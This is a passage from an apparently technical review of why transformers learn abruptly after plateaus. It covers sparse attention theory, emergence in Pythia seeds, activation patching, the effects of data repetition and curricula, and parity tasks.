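Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They took the weights that determine the attention pattern from a finished run, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random values. The plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead froze the finished feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It also remained when they froze the finished output layer and embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Freezing the embeddings is an important control because freezing an attention pattern also means freezing the embeddings it depends on. The results show the same asymmetry as the calculation above.

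These experiments explain the length of the plateau better than the suddenness of the drop. Gopalani and colleagues made this objection to an earlier claim that softmax prolongs plateaus, because shortening a plateau doesn't explain why the loss falls so sharply when it ends. We still need the feedback between attention and the other weights to explain the sharp drop. Gopalani and Hu also leave open why attention learns slowly.

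### When abilities appear in Pythia

Nobody can write down the correct attention pattern for ordinary text in advance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University, therefore studies finished training runs. It uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Most of the runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). Each run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints, which are closely spaced at first and 1,000 steps apart after step 1,000.

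Baherwani and colleagues define a task as one prompt with one correct next token. They count a model as having the ability if its final checkpoint ranks that token as most likely. If it does, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint that does so, and take the midpoint between that checkpoint and the previous one as the point of emergence. Binary search works only if a model that has solved the task keeps solving it, and they report that this held.

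They used four tasks:

- copying a string of numbers, in which the model sees the whole string and then the same string without its last number
- completing a word that appeared earlier, such as supplying "tion" after a second "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- indirect object identification, in which Mary and John are together, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient

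All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to copy the string, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The successful runs learned it at widely scattered points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Word completion appeared early even in small models, whereas most runs about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) never learned indirect object identification. These results agree with *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, in which the seed often determined whether a model of a given size succeeded.

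The jump also appears in the probability of the correct number, so it isn't an artefact of requiring the right token to come first. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the same experiments, reports that in one 410-million-parameter run this probability stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the scatter to the random initial weights, but their data can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the order of the training text, because Van der Wal and colleagues changed both with every seed. Van der Wal and colleagues also shuffled the documents before cutting them into training sequences, so two runs trained on different sequences, not just the same sequences in a different order.

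The final-checkpoint rule also counts a model as never having learned an ability if the model learned it and later lost it. This may matter for the smaller models, because van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmarks fell between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters.

### Copying attention patterns across the jump

To find out what a model lacked just before the jump, Baherwani and colleagues used a technique called activation patching, which overwrites part of one network's internal activity with values from another. For the string-copying task it works as follows:

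1. They run the prompt through the first checkpoint that solves the task and record each head's attention pattern.
2. They run the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, and overwrite one head's pattern with the recorded one. The head still combines the older checkpoint's own information about the tokens, and all other weights stay as they were.
3. They measure how much the probability of the correct number rises, then repeat the procedure for every other head.
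4. They discard heads that moved attention towards the first token of the prompt from every position. Many heads use the first token as a default place to look, so this change reveals little about the task.
5. They rank the remaining heads by their effect and patch up to 16 of the best at once.

Two of the top heads had easily interpreted patterns: one attended to the previous token and the other to the number to copy. Before the jump, both had spread their attention roughly evenly. According to the blog post, patching these two recovered most of the rise in probability, and patching more heads recovered more of it. On all four tasks, patching 16 heads closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. In indirect object identification, one of the heads had mistakenly given John considerable attention and then moved most of it to Mary.

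The older checkpoint could therefore nearly do the task already, since it could read out and use the right number once its attention pointed to it. The theory predicts this shortly before a transition. In the solvable model at time 4,900, moving all attention to the relevant token would immediately produce 44% of the total fall in the loss, compared with 0.7% without the change. At time zero, the same change would not reduce the loss, because the weight matrix is still empty. Successful patching depends on weights that have been improving throughout the plateau, so it identifies what the model still lacked at the end of the plateau but doesn't explain what took up most of that time.

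#### How much weight the patching result can bear

The most obvious weakness is how Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads. They ranked the heads by their effect on a prompt, then measured the combined effect on the same prompt. Because they had hundreds of heads to choose from, some of the gain could be specific to that prompt. A stricter test would be to choose the heads on one prompt and patch them on another.

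In the 410-million-parameter models, pairs of string-copying prompts shared an average of 6 of their top 16 heads, 4.7 times the overlap expected by chance. So the heads aren't arbitrary, but more than half of them change with the prompt. Agreement also varied between runs, from 10 shared heads in the best run to 2 in the worst, which is barely more than chance.

This check covers only seven of the ten runs because it excludes runs that failed on any of the prompts. All ten runs solved the prompt in the main experiment, so testing a single prompt makes the ability look more reliable than it is. Emergence times also differed between prompts for the same task, so some of the variation across seeds may reflect the particular prompt rather than copying in general. In the main experiment's example, the correct answer is a 9 after an 8, which a model could also get by counting.

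Another limitation is that neighbouring checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart, at about two million tokens per step, and the whole network changes in between. The attention patterns might have formed before the ability first appeared, at the same time, or slightly after. Patching can't determine the order, so it doesn't establish that these patterns would have given any warning.

An attention pattern also depends on computation in earlier layers. The copying head can attend to the right number only if those layers have prepared the information it uses to find the match. Patching its pattern supplies the result of that computation, so it could have restored the answer even if the slow part had been an earlier layer's feed-forward weights.

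Other work on Pythia suggests that the previous-token half is probably not the main source of the variation in timing. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four model sizes. It consistently emerged around step 1,000, somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. If copying needs a previous-token head and such heads appear at nearly the same time in every run, the variation must come mainly from the remaining parts. However, Trott looked at the strongest such head on ordinary stories, and the copying task may rely on different ones.

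*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that several kinds of specialised head, including the name-mover heads used in indirect object identification, emerge after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes. This is harder to reconcile with the finding that larger models acquire abilities earlier. Both findings can be true if the heads begin to form at about the same time but take longer in small models to become strong enough to outweigh the wrong answers. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the Pythia seeds.

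The Pythia experiments also cover only simple tasks and models with fewer than half a billion parameters. The blog post calls these findings "purely observational". That description overlooks the patching, which is an intervention, but it is accurate about training, because nobody altered attention while the Pythia models were learning. Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to study what happens when attention is altered during training.

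### A task with a known pattern

In the linear-map task, the model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is the parity of three of the original bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. A fixed matrix with one row per output specifies which three bits count, so the correct attention pattern is the same as the matrix.

A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task in a series of jumps. Baherwani and colleagues separated the loss by output bit and found that the model learned one row of the matrix at each jump. In the jump they examined most closely, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the attention entropy of two heads dropped sharply as the loss for one bit went to zero. The two heads had spread their attention almost evenly, then concentrated it on the three relevant bits, which they covered jointly. Different seeds learned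 the rows in different orders and at different times. In this example the entropy fell together with the loss, so it tracked the jump but gave no advance warning of it.

They then added a bonus to every head's attention scores at the positions marked in the matrix, before the softmax. The plateaus vanished, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, a normal model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus converged in under 1,000. Because softmax keeps the total attention at one, the bonus redirects attention without amplifying it, unlike the multiplication that Gopalani and Hu used.

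The experiment shows that finding the relevant bits is the hard part, but this difficulty may not be specific to attention. A partial answer to parity earns no reward, because someone who knows two of the three bits can still only guess. Gopalani and Hu cite earlier research that found abrupt learning of parity in several kinds of network. The bonus reveals which bits matter, which should help any network, with or without attention.

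#### Context length and sparsity

With 16 input bits, models unexpectedly learned most easily when each output depended on very few bits or on nearly all of them, and they struggled when it depended on about half. With 8 input bits, they learned every version of the task. With 32, they almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32.

A sparser attention pattern isn't always harder to learn. Outputs that depend on a single bit are easy because the model only has to copy that bit, with no parity to compute, and outputs that depend on every bit are also easy because they need uniform attention, which is roughly what the model has when training starts.

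The blog post suggests that the model searches through possible patterns, because the number of patterns is also largest when half the bits are relevant. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. But the count can't be the whole explanation, because two bits out of 32 is not among the cases reported as learnable, even though it has only 496 possible patterns, fewer than the 16-bit task that models do learn. Gradient descent doesn't try patterns one by one, and a longer input also weakens the signal from each relevant bit.

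Baherwani and colleagues used cellular automata to vary the context length in a task other than parity. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells that is updated repeatedly, with each cell's next colour depending on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model saw 16 successive rows produced by one of 256 rules, and had to work out the rule from the earlier rows. The relevant cells were always three adjacent ones, however long the rows were.

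As the rows grew from 4 to 256 cells, learning changed from smooth to abrupt. The plateau lengthened roughly in proportion to row length, though the paper gives no exponent, and at 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus on the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. The number of rules, colours and times the rule was applied mostly made no difference to the plateau, although they affected how hard the task was to finish. Adding more rows to the context first shortened the plateau, because the model had more evidence about the rule, and then lengthened it.

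These results support the theory's claim that irrelevant tokens prolong the plateau. They are cleaner evidence than the parity results because, once the model attends to the relevant tokens, the remaining task is the same at every length.

### More heads, more layers and other architectures

If each head has some chance of finding the right pattern, a model with more heads should learn sooner. More heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues also split a fixed model width of 128 among different numbers of heads. Even 128 heads of width 1 learned the linear map quickly. Heads this narrow learned the cellular automata much more slowly, probably because they couldn't carry enough information about the rule.

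Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, saw something similar in a two-layer transformer that learned an induction circuit. Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task when the other seven were disabled, though at different times, and the full set learned faster than any head alone. The heads didn't seem to learn independently when trained together, since one that emerged second in the full network was among the slower ones by itself.

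This gives a partial explanation of why larger Pythia models acquire abilities earlier, since they have more heads. But they also have more layers, and extra layers slowed or stopped learning on the linear map, where models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve the task in 10,000 steps. More layers helped on the cellular automata with several rules. Baherwani and colleagues didn't vary heads and layers separately in language models, so the number of heads is a plausible but unestablished cause of the size effect there.

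They also replaced attention with MLP-Mixer, an architecture originally designed for images. It combines information from different positions through fixed learned weights rather than by comparing the contents of tokens. MLP-Mixer learned the linear map about ten times as fast as the transformer. It did worse on the cellular automata, probably because it has to learn the three-cell window separately at every position, while attention can express it once as a relative distance.

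With 32 input bits, three of them relevant, the transformer made no progress. Neither did Mamba, RWKV and several other recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a running memory instead of attending back to earlier tokens. So long plateaus on this task also occur in networks without attention. They arise whenever a network has difficulty finding the relevant positions, which transformers find through attention.

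### Delays in other parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues tested individual parts of an induction circuit by supplying them during training. Their model saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. During the plateau, the model guessed between the two labels in the sequence, with 50% accuracy.

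Singh and colleagues divided the circuit's work into the first-layer operation (passing each character's information to the label after it), matching (finding the label to attend to) and copying (passing that label to the output). They "clamped" some of these operations, fixing them at their correct values throughout training, and let the model learn the rest. For clarity, they allowed only one head in the second layer.

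| Supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 steps |
| previous-token attention only | almost the same |
| the whole first-layer operation | plateau, then a sharper fall over about 75,000 steps |
| copying of the label | short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 steps |
| first-layer operation and copying | nearly smooth |
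| first-layer operation and matching | smooth from the start |

Supplying the correct previous-token attention barely shortened the plateau, so learning that pattern can't have been the main bottleneck, even though the finished circuit needs it. The plateau disappeared when the model was given everything that determines where the second layer attends, which agrees with Gopalani and Hu. But the plateau also became much shorter when the model was given the copying operation, which concerns what a head does with a token after attending to it.

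Singh and colleagues found that the transition came later when they increased either the number of different characters or the number of labels, but the two changes slowed different operations. With more characters, the model took longer to learn matching but not copying. With more labels, copying took much longer to learn, while matching took as long as before. The added delay in that case came from the weights that pass the label on, even though the model still had to learn where to attend.

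## Experiments that repeat training data

Singh and colleagues delayed a transition by training on more varied data, with more kinds of character or more labels. Repetition makes training data less varied, and it can make a transition happen earlier. Zucchet and colleagues studied two forms of repetition that are common in ordinary text. In-context repetition means the relevant token appears several times within one training sequence, as a person's name does in a news story. Cross-sample repetition means some items appear in many more training sequences than others, as famous people do.

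In the solvable model, attention and the weight matrix speed up each other's learning. Repetition within a context gives the relevant token more attention from the start, while repetition across samples makes one part of the matrix quicker to learn.

### Several copies in one sequence

Attention starts out uniform, so *B* copies of the relevant token together get a share of *B*/*T*. This makes the signal for learning the matrix *B* times as strong, and the signal for learning attention grows by the same factor. *T* is therefore replaced by *T*/*B* in the time scale of the plateau:

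time scale = √*d*·*T*/*B*.

A sequence of 512 tokens with four copies behaves like a sequence of 128 tokens with one. For *d* = 64, the plateau shrinks from about 5,600 units of time to about 1,400. In simulations, the fitted exponent of *B* was −0.99, close to the −1 that the formula implies.

The copies also make the task easier, because the attention pattern no longer has to be as sparse. The solvable model learns to spread its attention over all *B* positions, so it can't handle sequences with only one copy. Zucchet and colleagues therefore had to test it with as many copies as in training. The formula gives how much sooner the model learns the easier task, but it doesn't show that training on that task helps with the original one.

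In full two-layer transformers trained with Adam, the effect was a little weaker. The plateau's length was proportional to *B* to the power −0.80, so doubling the number of copies shortened it by about 43%.

### One token in many sequences

To model cross-sample repetition, Zucchet and colleagues drew each sequence at random as before, but with probability *p* they replaced the relevant token with a fixed special token. The other tokens were still new in every sequence.

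The special token always points in the same direction in the *d*-dimensional input space, so with a suitable choice of axes, the model needs only one column of its matrix to handle it. For *d* = 64 and *p* = 0.5, the relevant token varies 65 times as much in this direction as in any other, and the model learns the corresponding column much earlier than the rest. Attending to the relevant position then reduces the error on half of the sequences, even though most of the matrix is still near zero, so attention to that position rises. Because the relevant position is the same in every sequence, the extra attention also strengthens the signal for the other columns, and the model learns those next.

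From the equations near the start of training, Zucchet and colleagues derived that this divides the length of the plateau by

√(*p*²*d* + (1 − *p*)²).

For *d* = 64, the factor is about 1.2 at *p* = 0.1 and about 4 at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 1 it is 8, which completely cancels the effect of the dimension because only one direction is left to learn.

The formula assumes that *d* is large and so omits a small term. Keeping that term gives √(1 + *p*²(*d* − 1)), which is 1.3 at *p* = 0.1 and 4.1 at *p* = 0.5 (this calculation is not in the paper). Either way, repeating a token more often than the others barely shortens the plateau until *p* is around 1/√*d*, or about 12% in this example.

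This time the test data contained no repetition, so the speed-up applies to the original task. Across the simulations, the plateau length followed the formula closely, with a fitted exponent of 1.02 compared with the formula's 1.

Repetition also slows later learning, because only a fraction 1 − *p* of the sequences carry information about the other columns. Once attention is in place, the model learns those columns at 1 − *p* times the usual speed. At *p* = 0.5, this slowdown is small compared with the time saved on the plateau. At *p* = 0.99, the same equations imply that the model needs at least 5,000 units of time to learn enough of the other columns to bring the loss on ordinary data down to 20%. For 512 tokens, that cancels all the time saved on the plateau.

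Full transformers showed the same trend, and the benefit grew with *d*, but no power law fit the results well, partly because the plateau was hard to measure. Learning speed after the transition began varied greatly with *p*, so Zucchet and colleagues timed when the loss fell to 80% of its starting value, instead of 20%. Their measurements therefore show that repetition makes the drop begin sooner, but do not establish that the drop also finishes sooner.

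### Repetition and the induction head

A more realistic test is associative recall, which transformers typically solve with an induction head. Each sequence consists of pairs of tokens, a key followed by its value, and ends with a query that matches one of the keys. The model has to output that key's value. The pairings change with every sequence, so memorising them does not help. Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on this task and defined the emergence time as the step at which accuracy reached 5%.

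For in-context repetition, they made the query appear among the keys *B* times on average. For cross-sample repetition, they made two tokens serve as the query more often than the others. They tested all models on sequences without repetition. In-context repetition made the ability emerge up to about 4 times as fast, and cross-sample repetition about twice as fast. They had expected in-context repetition to have the larger effect, because emergence time on this task depends more steeply on the number of pairs than on the size of the vocabulary.

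With heavier repetition, the models still learned the training data faster but did worse on the test. One reason could be that they learned to output the most frequent value in a sequence without looking for the query. Only the queried key can appear more than once, so a value that appears twice or more must be the answer. This shortcut fails on the test, where the correct value is no more frequent than the others.

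The shortcut also fails on the few training sequences in which the query appears exactly once. When the query appears eight times on average, fewer than 1 in 300 sequences are like this. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that these rare sequences explain why test accuracy started to rise late in training, in a pattern similar to grokking. Someone who timed the transition on the training data would have recorded when the model learned the shortcut, long before it learned recall.

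Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) first drew attention to in-context repetition with an experiment in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained a transformer on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another character to label. In "bursty" sequences, the queried character appeared three times among the eight. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't use the shortcut of choosing the most common label.

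Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or read them from context. As the share of bursty sequences increased, models became better at labelling unfamiliar characters from context and worse at recalling labels from training. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Repeating a character within a sequence therefore favoured reading from context, and repeating it across sequences favoured memorisation. Models could do both when a few characters were very common and many were rare, as with words in natural language.

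Chan and colleagues studied which strategy a model prefers, not when a transition happens. Under the sparse-attention theory, one possible reason for the preference is that in-context repetition makes the induction head form earlier. However, some models in Chan and colleagues' experiments relied on context at first and later moved towards memorised labels, so learning to use context early did not guarantee that the ability would last.

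### Repeating whole examples

The special token in the solvable model comes back in a new sequence each time. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, instead repeated exact copies of entire training examples. They trained transformers with 22 to 35 million parameters on three mathematical tasks:

- finding the greatest common divisor of two integers up to a million
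- multiplying two such integers modulo 67
- calculating the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space

The experiments used a fixed total number of training examples and varied how many were distinct. Modular multiplication gave the clearest abrupt transitions, with flat stretches followed by jumps to about 51% and then 99% accuracy. The table shows the results after 600 million examples.

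| Distinct examples | Average times each is shown | Runs above 50% accuracy | Runs reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| unlimited | about 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Models trained on too few distinct examples overfitted, with their test loss rising while their training loss kept falling. Those trained on too many learned almost nothing in the time available. An intermediate number worked best, but even then, runs that differed only in their random seed had different outcomes.

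Charton and Kempe trained models to find greatest common divisors and counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 each model got right. After about a billion training examples, counting repeats, models trained on 25 million distinct examples got 62 right on average, compared with 27 for models given unlimited fresh data. Models trained on a million distinct examples were ahead early on but stopped improving at 21.

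Four-layer models trained on fresh data never learned to compute the eigenvalues of 10-by-10 matrices within the training budget. Models in earlier work had needed eight layers for this task. With repeated data, 4 of 30 four-layer models reached 99% accuracy.

#### A small repeated set inside a large one

A small dataset provides repetition but leads to overfitting, while a large one avoids overfitting but provides little repetition. Charton and Kempe combined the two in what they call two-set training. They picked a small set of examples at random, drew from it with a fixed probability, and took the rest of the training data from a much larger set.

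For greatest common divisors, the small set had 50,000 examples and supplied a quarter of the training data, so each example appeared about 3,000 times. Models trained on 600 million examples, 100 million of them distinct, got 69 divisors right, compared with 27 without the small set. For multiplication, 2.5 million repeated examples supplied a quarter of the training data, and the rest came from an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Of 26 runs, 24 passed 50% accuracy and 15 reached 99%, while none of the 30 runs on fresh data alone passed 50%.

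These are the best settings from a search, and nearby settings could do much worse. In the successful multiplication runs, each repeated example appeared about 60 times. When a set of 1 million examples supplied a tenth of the data, each one also appeared about 60 times, but none of the 26 runs passed 50%. The number of repeats per example therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

On the greatest-common-divisor task, replacing the examples in the small set after each had appeared 25 times gave similar results to keeping them throughout training, for a suitable set size. Charton and Kempe also found that choosing the repeated examples deliberately rarely improved the final score, though it may have sped up learning. With a set that contained more small integers and more large common divisors, the fastest run got 60 divisors right after 88 million examples, compared with 373 million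 for a random set. This comparison somewhat favours the chosen set, because its figure is the fastest of 20 runs and the random set's is the fastest of 12.

#### Whether attention explains it

One experiment suggests that the solvable model, in which a repeated token helps attention develop earlier, does not directly explain these results. When Charton and Kempe put repeated and fresh examples into separate batches, in the same overall proportions, the benefit of repetition disappeared. Models never got more than 15 common divisors right, and their accuracy on multiplication stayed around 4%. The solvable model can't account for this difference because it follows the gradient averaged over all the data, which is the same however the examples are grouped.

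The repeated data are also very different from the special token, which picks out one direction in the input space, whereas 50,000 random examples presumably cover many. The experiments are good evidence that repetition affects the timing of abrupt transitions, but Charton and Kempe report no measurements of attention that could show whether it is the mechanism, and they leave open how a transformer treats a familiar example differently from a new one.

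### The price in generalisation

Language-model developers usually try to avoid repeated data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) measured how much repetition can harm a model. They trained language models on 100 billion tokens each, most of them unique and the rest many repeats of a small sample of text. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that repeats made up 10% of training, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size trained without repeated data.

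Repeating data a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny sample very many times. The damage was greatest in between, where the model could memorise the repeated text but had to use much of its capacity to do so. Hernandez and colleagues use rough numbers to illustrate why training favours memorisation even when it makes the model worse at nearly all text. Suppose that the model's loss is normally 2.0 nats per token, and that memorising the repeated 10% of training tokens cuts the loss on them to zero but raises it to 2.2 on the rest. The average loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 nats, slightly better than before.

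Repetition can also create a plateau as well as shorten one. When half of the training data consisted of repeats, the test loss of the worst-affected models stayed on a long plateau partway through training. When 90% did, the test loss rose in the middle of training before falling again.

Repeated data hurt copying especially badly. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful frequency, performance on a copying test fell, at worst, to that of a normal model a third the size. On ordinary text, the same data reduced performance by at most the equivalent of a 15% cut in model size. The attention pattern that identifies induction heads also weakened disproportionately. Repeating documents therefore damaged induction heads, even though they form sooner when the relevant token is repeated in context.

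These findings are compatible because repeating a name within a document teaches a model to look back and copy, a skill that works for any name, while repeating a document across training teaches it to remember that document. However, Hernandez and colleagues measured how well models copied, not when they learned to. A model could acquire induction heads early and still end up with weaker ones.

#### When a transition reverses

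In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tracked a similar competition as they trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by a fixed set of Markov chains. The model almost never saw the same sequence twice, but if the set was small, each chain recurred often. A model can predict the next token either by recognising which familiar chain produced the sequence or by estimating the chain's rules from the sequence. Only the second method, which needs an induction head, works well on unfamiliar chains.

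Models trained on few chains did well on those chains and badly on new ones. In one comparison after 839 training steps, this gap almost disappeared when models were trained on more than 64 chains. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped suddenly at around step 600 as an induction head emerged, then slowly rose again. Recognising familiar chains eventually gave a slightly lower training loss, so the model gradually switched to that method.

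The gradual reversal improved the training loss, so the loss curve alone would not have shown that performance on new chains was getting worse. The reversal also means that knowing when an ability emerges doesn't tell us whether the model will keep it. Zucchet and colleagues cite this work as an example of a trade-off between learning speed and generalisation. The work provides strong evidence on generalisation, but less on whether fewer chains would have made the induction head form sooner.

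Model size affects how much repetition is safe. When Park and colleagues made their model four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before the more general method dominated. Hernandez and colleagues found that the most damaging number of repeats was lower for larger language models. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that each further repeat does more harm than the last, and that the harm grows faster for larger models and for smaller amounts of unique data. Its formula predicts a language model's overall loss, not the step at which a particular ability appears. Since repetition does more harm as models grow, the speed-ups seen in small transformers may not occur at the amounts of repetition a large model can tolerate.

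### Triggering a transition or hastening it

Charton and Kempe describe modular multiplication as a task that repetition allows models to learn, which suggests that repetition triggers the transition. In the solvable model, repetition only speeds up a transition that would happen anyway. An experiment with a fixed budget can't easily distinguish a transition that needs repetition from one that would otherwise happen later. In the earlier example with 512 tokens, if training stopped at 3,000 units of time, only the model with four copies would show a transition, although the other would reach it with more training.

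To see whether slower models would catch up, Charton and Kempe extended 19 runs with 100 million distinct examples and 19 with unlimited data from 600 million to 2 billion training examples. At 600 million, none of the 19 models with 100 million distinct examples had learned multiplication. One had learned it by 1 billion and five by 2 billion, so some models that appeared unable to learn the task within the original budget only needed more training.

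None of the 19 models with unlimited data learned the task by the end of training. This is the best evidence that repetition triggers the transition, but it is weak. If repetition made no difference, a gap as large as five successful runs against none would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The 19 models might also have learned the task if training had continued.

The extended runs also don't show whether the model needed more training or more repeats, because both increased together. By 2 billion examples, a model trained on 100 million distinct ones had seen each about 20 times, similar to the number of repeats in the successful shorter runs. Stopping the repetition before the transition would help separate the two explanations. If the transition still occurred on fresh data, the model would not need repetition at the moment of change, although the earlier repeats could still have contributed.

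Repetition can also prevent a transition during a run. Charton and Kempe trained ten models on eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, repeating the same 200,000 examples. In all ten, the test loss flattened after about 2 million training examples, or ten passes through the data. It then fell again in four runs, and accuracy rose above 95%. The other six models began to overfit before this second drop could occur, and their accuracy stayed at about 2%.

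In these runs, a rising test loss before the second drop was a sign that the transition would not come. But in grokking, the test loss can rise for most of a run before it falls, and the recall models with heavy repetition also recovered late. A developer who used this sign to abandon runs could discard some that would eventually have succeeded.

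## Experiments that change the order or mix of data

Charton and Kempe kept the amount of repetition constant throughout each run. Researchers can also change the data during training, for example by showing easy examples before hard ones. A deliberate order like this is called a curriculum. If a plateau lasts until the network has learned where to attend, data that teach this quickly should help most at the start, even if other data work better later.

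### Facts about invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested this idea on factual recall. They invented people with unique names and six attributes each: date of birth, place of birth, university, field of study, employer and current city. They generated biographies with one sentence per attribute, in random order. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

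Names do not predict the attributes, so a model that has not learned about a particular person can do no better than predict the overall frequencies. With 200 equally likely universities, for instance, its lowest expected loss on the university is ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. A lower average loss requires the model to have learned about individuals.

The standard run trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each. With 64,000 people, each appears about 32 times. The loss fell quickly to the level of guessing, stayed there, and fell again once the model began to connect people with their attributes. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. This fits the simple statistical explanation that a model must see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person.

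Zucchet and colleagues also tested the role of attention by training a new model from scratch while replacing its attention patterns with those of a reference model saved at a chosen step. Using patterns from after the reference model's plateau removed the plateau in the new model. Unlike the patching in Pythia, this changes attention while the model learns, so it is direct evidence about why the plateau lasts as long as it does. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the reference model was then attending to the words that identify the attribute rather than to the name.

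Attention to the name rose throughout the loss plateau, so it is a precursor, like Gopalani and Hu's attention measure. A recurrent network without attention went through the same phases.

#### Common and rare people

In real text, some people appear far more often than others. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues made the probability of the *i*-th person proportional to *i* to the power −*s*. At *s* = 0, everyone is equally common. The plateau was shortest when *s* was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. It was longer at higher values, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

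With 64,000 people and *s* = 0.7, I calculate that the most common 1% supply about 23% of the biographies, and that the rarest person appears about 10 times in the run, instead of 32 with an even distribution. The model leaves the plateau sooner but then learns the rare people slowly. The best distribution for final performance was more uneven when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then takes up more of the run.

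#### From few people to many

Changing the data distribution during training can avoid this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues first trained a model on a subset of the people, then on everyone equally. The model gained more knowledge than it did with either a uniform distribution or the best fixed uneven one, especially when there were many people. With 128,000 people, the model trained on this schedule reached 94.92% accuracy.

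To test whether the schedule helped only by giving the model fewer people to learn for part of the run, Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on just 83,000 people throughout. It reached 97.72% accuracy on them, which amounts to 63.26% on the full 128,000. The scheduled model's accuracy on the full set was much higher, so having fewer people to learn does not fully explain the schedule's benefit.

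This is probably because the attention patterns learned on the first group also work for everyone else. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group after another, it learned new groups increasingly quickly until the falling learning rate slowed it down. But it forgot the earlier groups. In related experiments, fine-tuning on new people erased much of the old knowledge within a few hundred steps, mainly by damaging the feed-forward layers, which store the facts. The attention patterns barely changed. An order that makes a transition happen earlier can therefore also erase what the model learned first. Starting with a few people and adding more avoids this because the first group stays in the data.

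Zucchet and colleagues tuned the learning rate in all their experiments, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gain. However, they ran only one seed per setting in the data distribution experiments. The gain was greatest where the model was only starting to acquire knowledge within the training budget, which suggests that the schedule makes the transition happen earlier rather than making it possible.

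### Parity, where order provably matters

A parity task is a harder test because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the relevant bits. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies datasets in which most inputs have bits that are equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a small fraction ρ have bits biased towards +1. The curriculum starts with the biased inputs and then uses the whole dataset. Biased inputs can be identified by counting their −1s, so the curriculum doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant.

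Suppose three bits are relevant and each bit of a biased input is +1 with probability 90%. If one relevant bit is −1, the label is −1 unless exactly one of the other two relevant bits is −1, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The table gives the probability that the label is −1.

| Inputs | A relevant bit is −1 | A relevant bit is +1 | An irrelevant bit has either value |
|---|---|---|---|
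| uniform | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| biased towards +1 | 82% | 18% | 24% |

With uniform inputs, no single bit gives any information about the label. With biased inputs, each relevant bit does and the irrelevant ones don't, so a network can find the relevant bits one at a time. In general, if each bit has an average value of μ and *k* bits are relevant, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label is

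μ^(*k*−1) − μ^(*k*+1),

and for an irrelevant bit it is zero. Here μ is 0.8 and *k* is 3, which gives 0.23. If biased inputs make up only 1% of a randomly ordered dataset, the signal in an average batch is about a hundred times weaker than in a batch of biased inputs.

#### The conditions of the theorem

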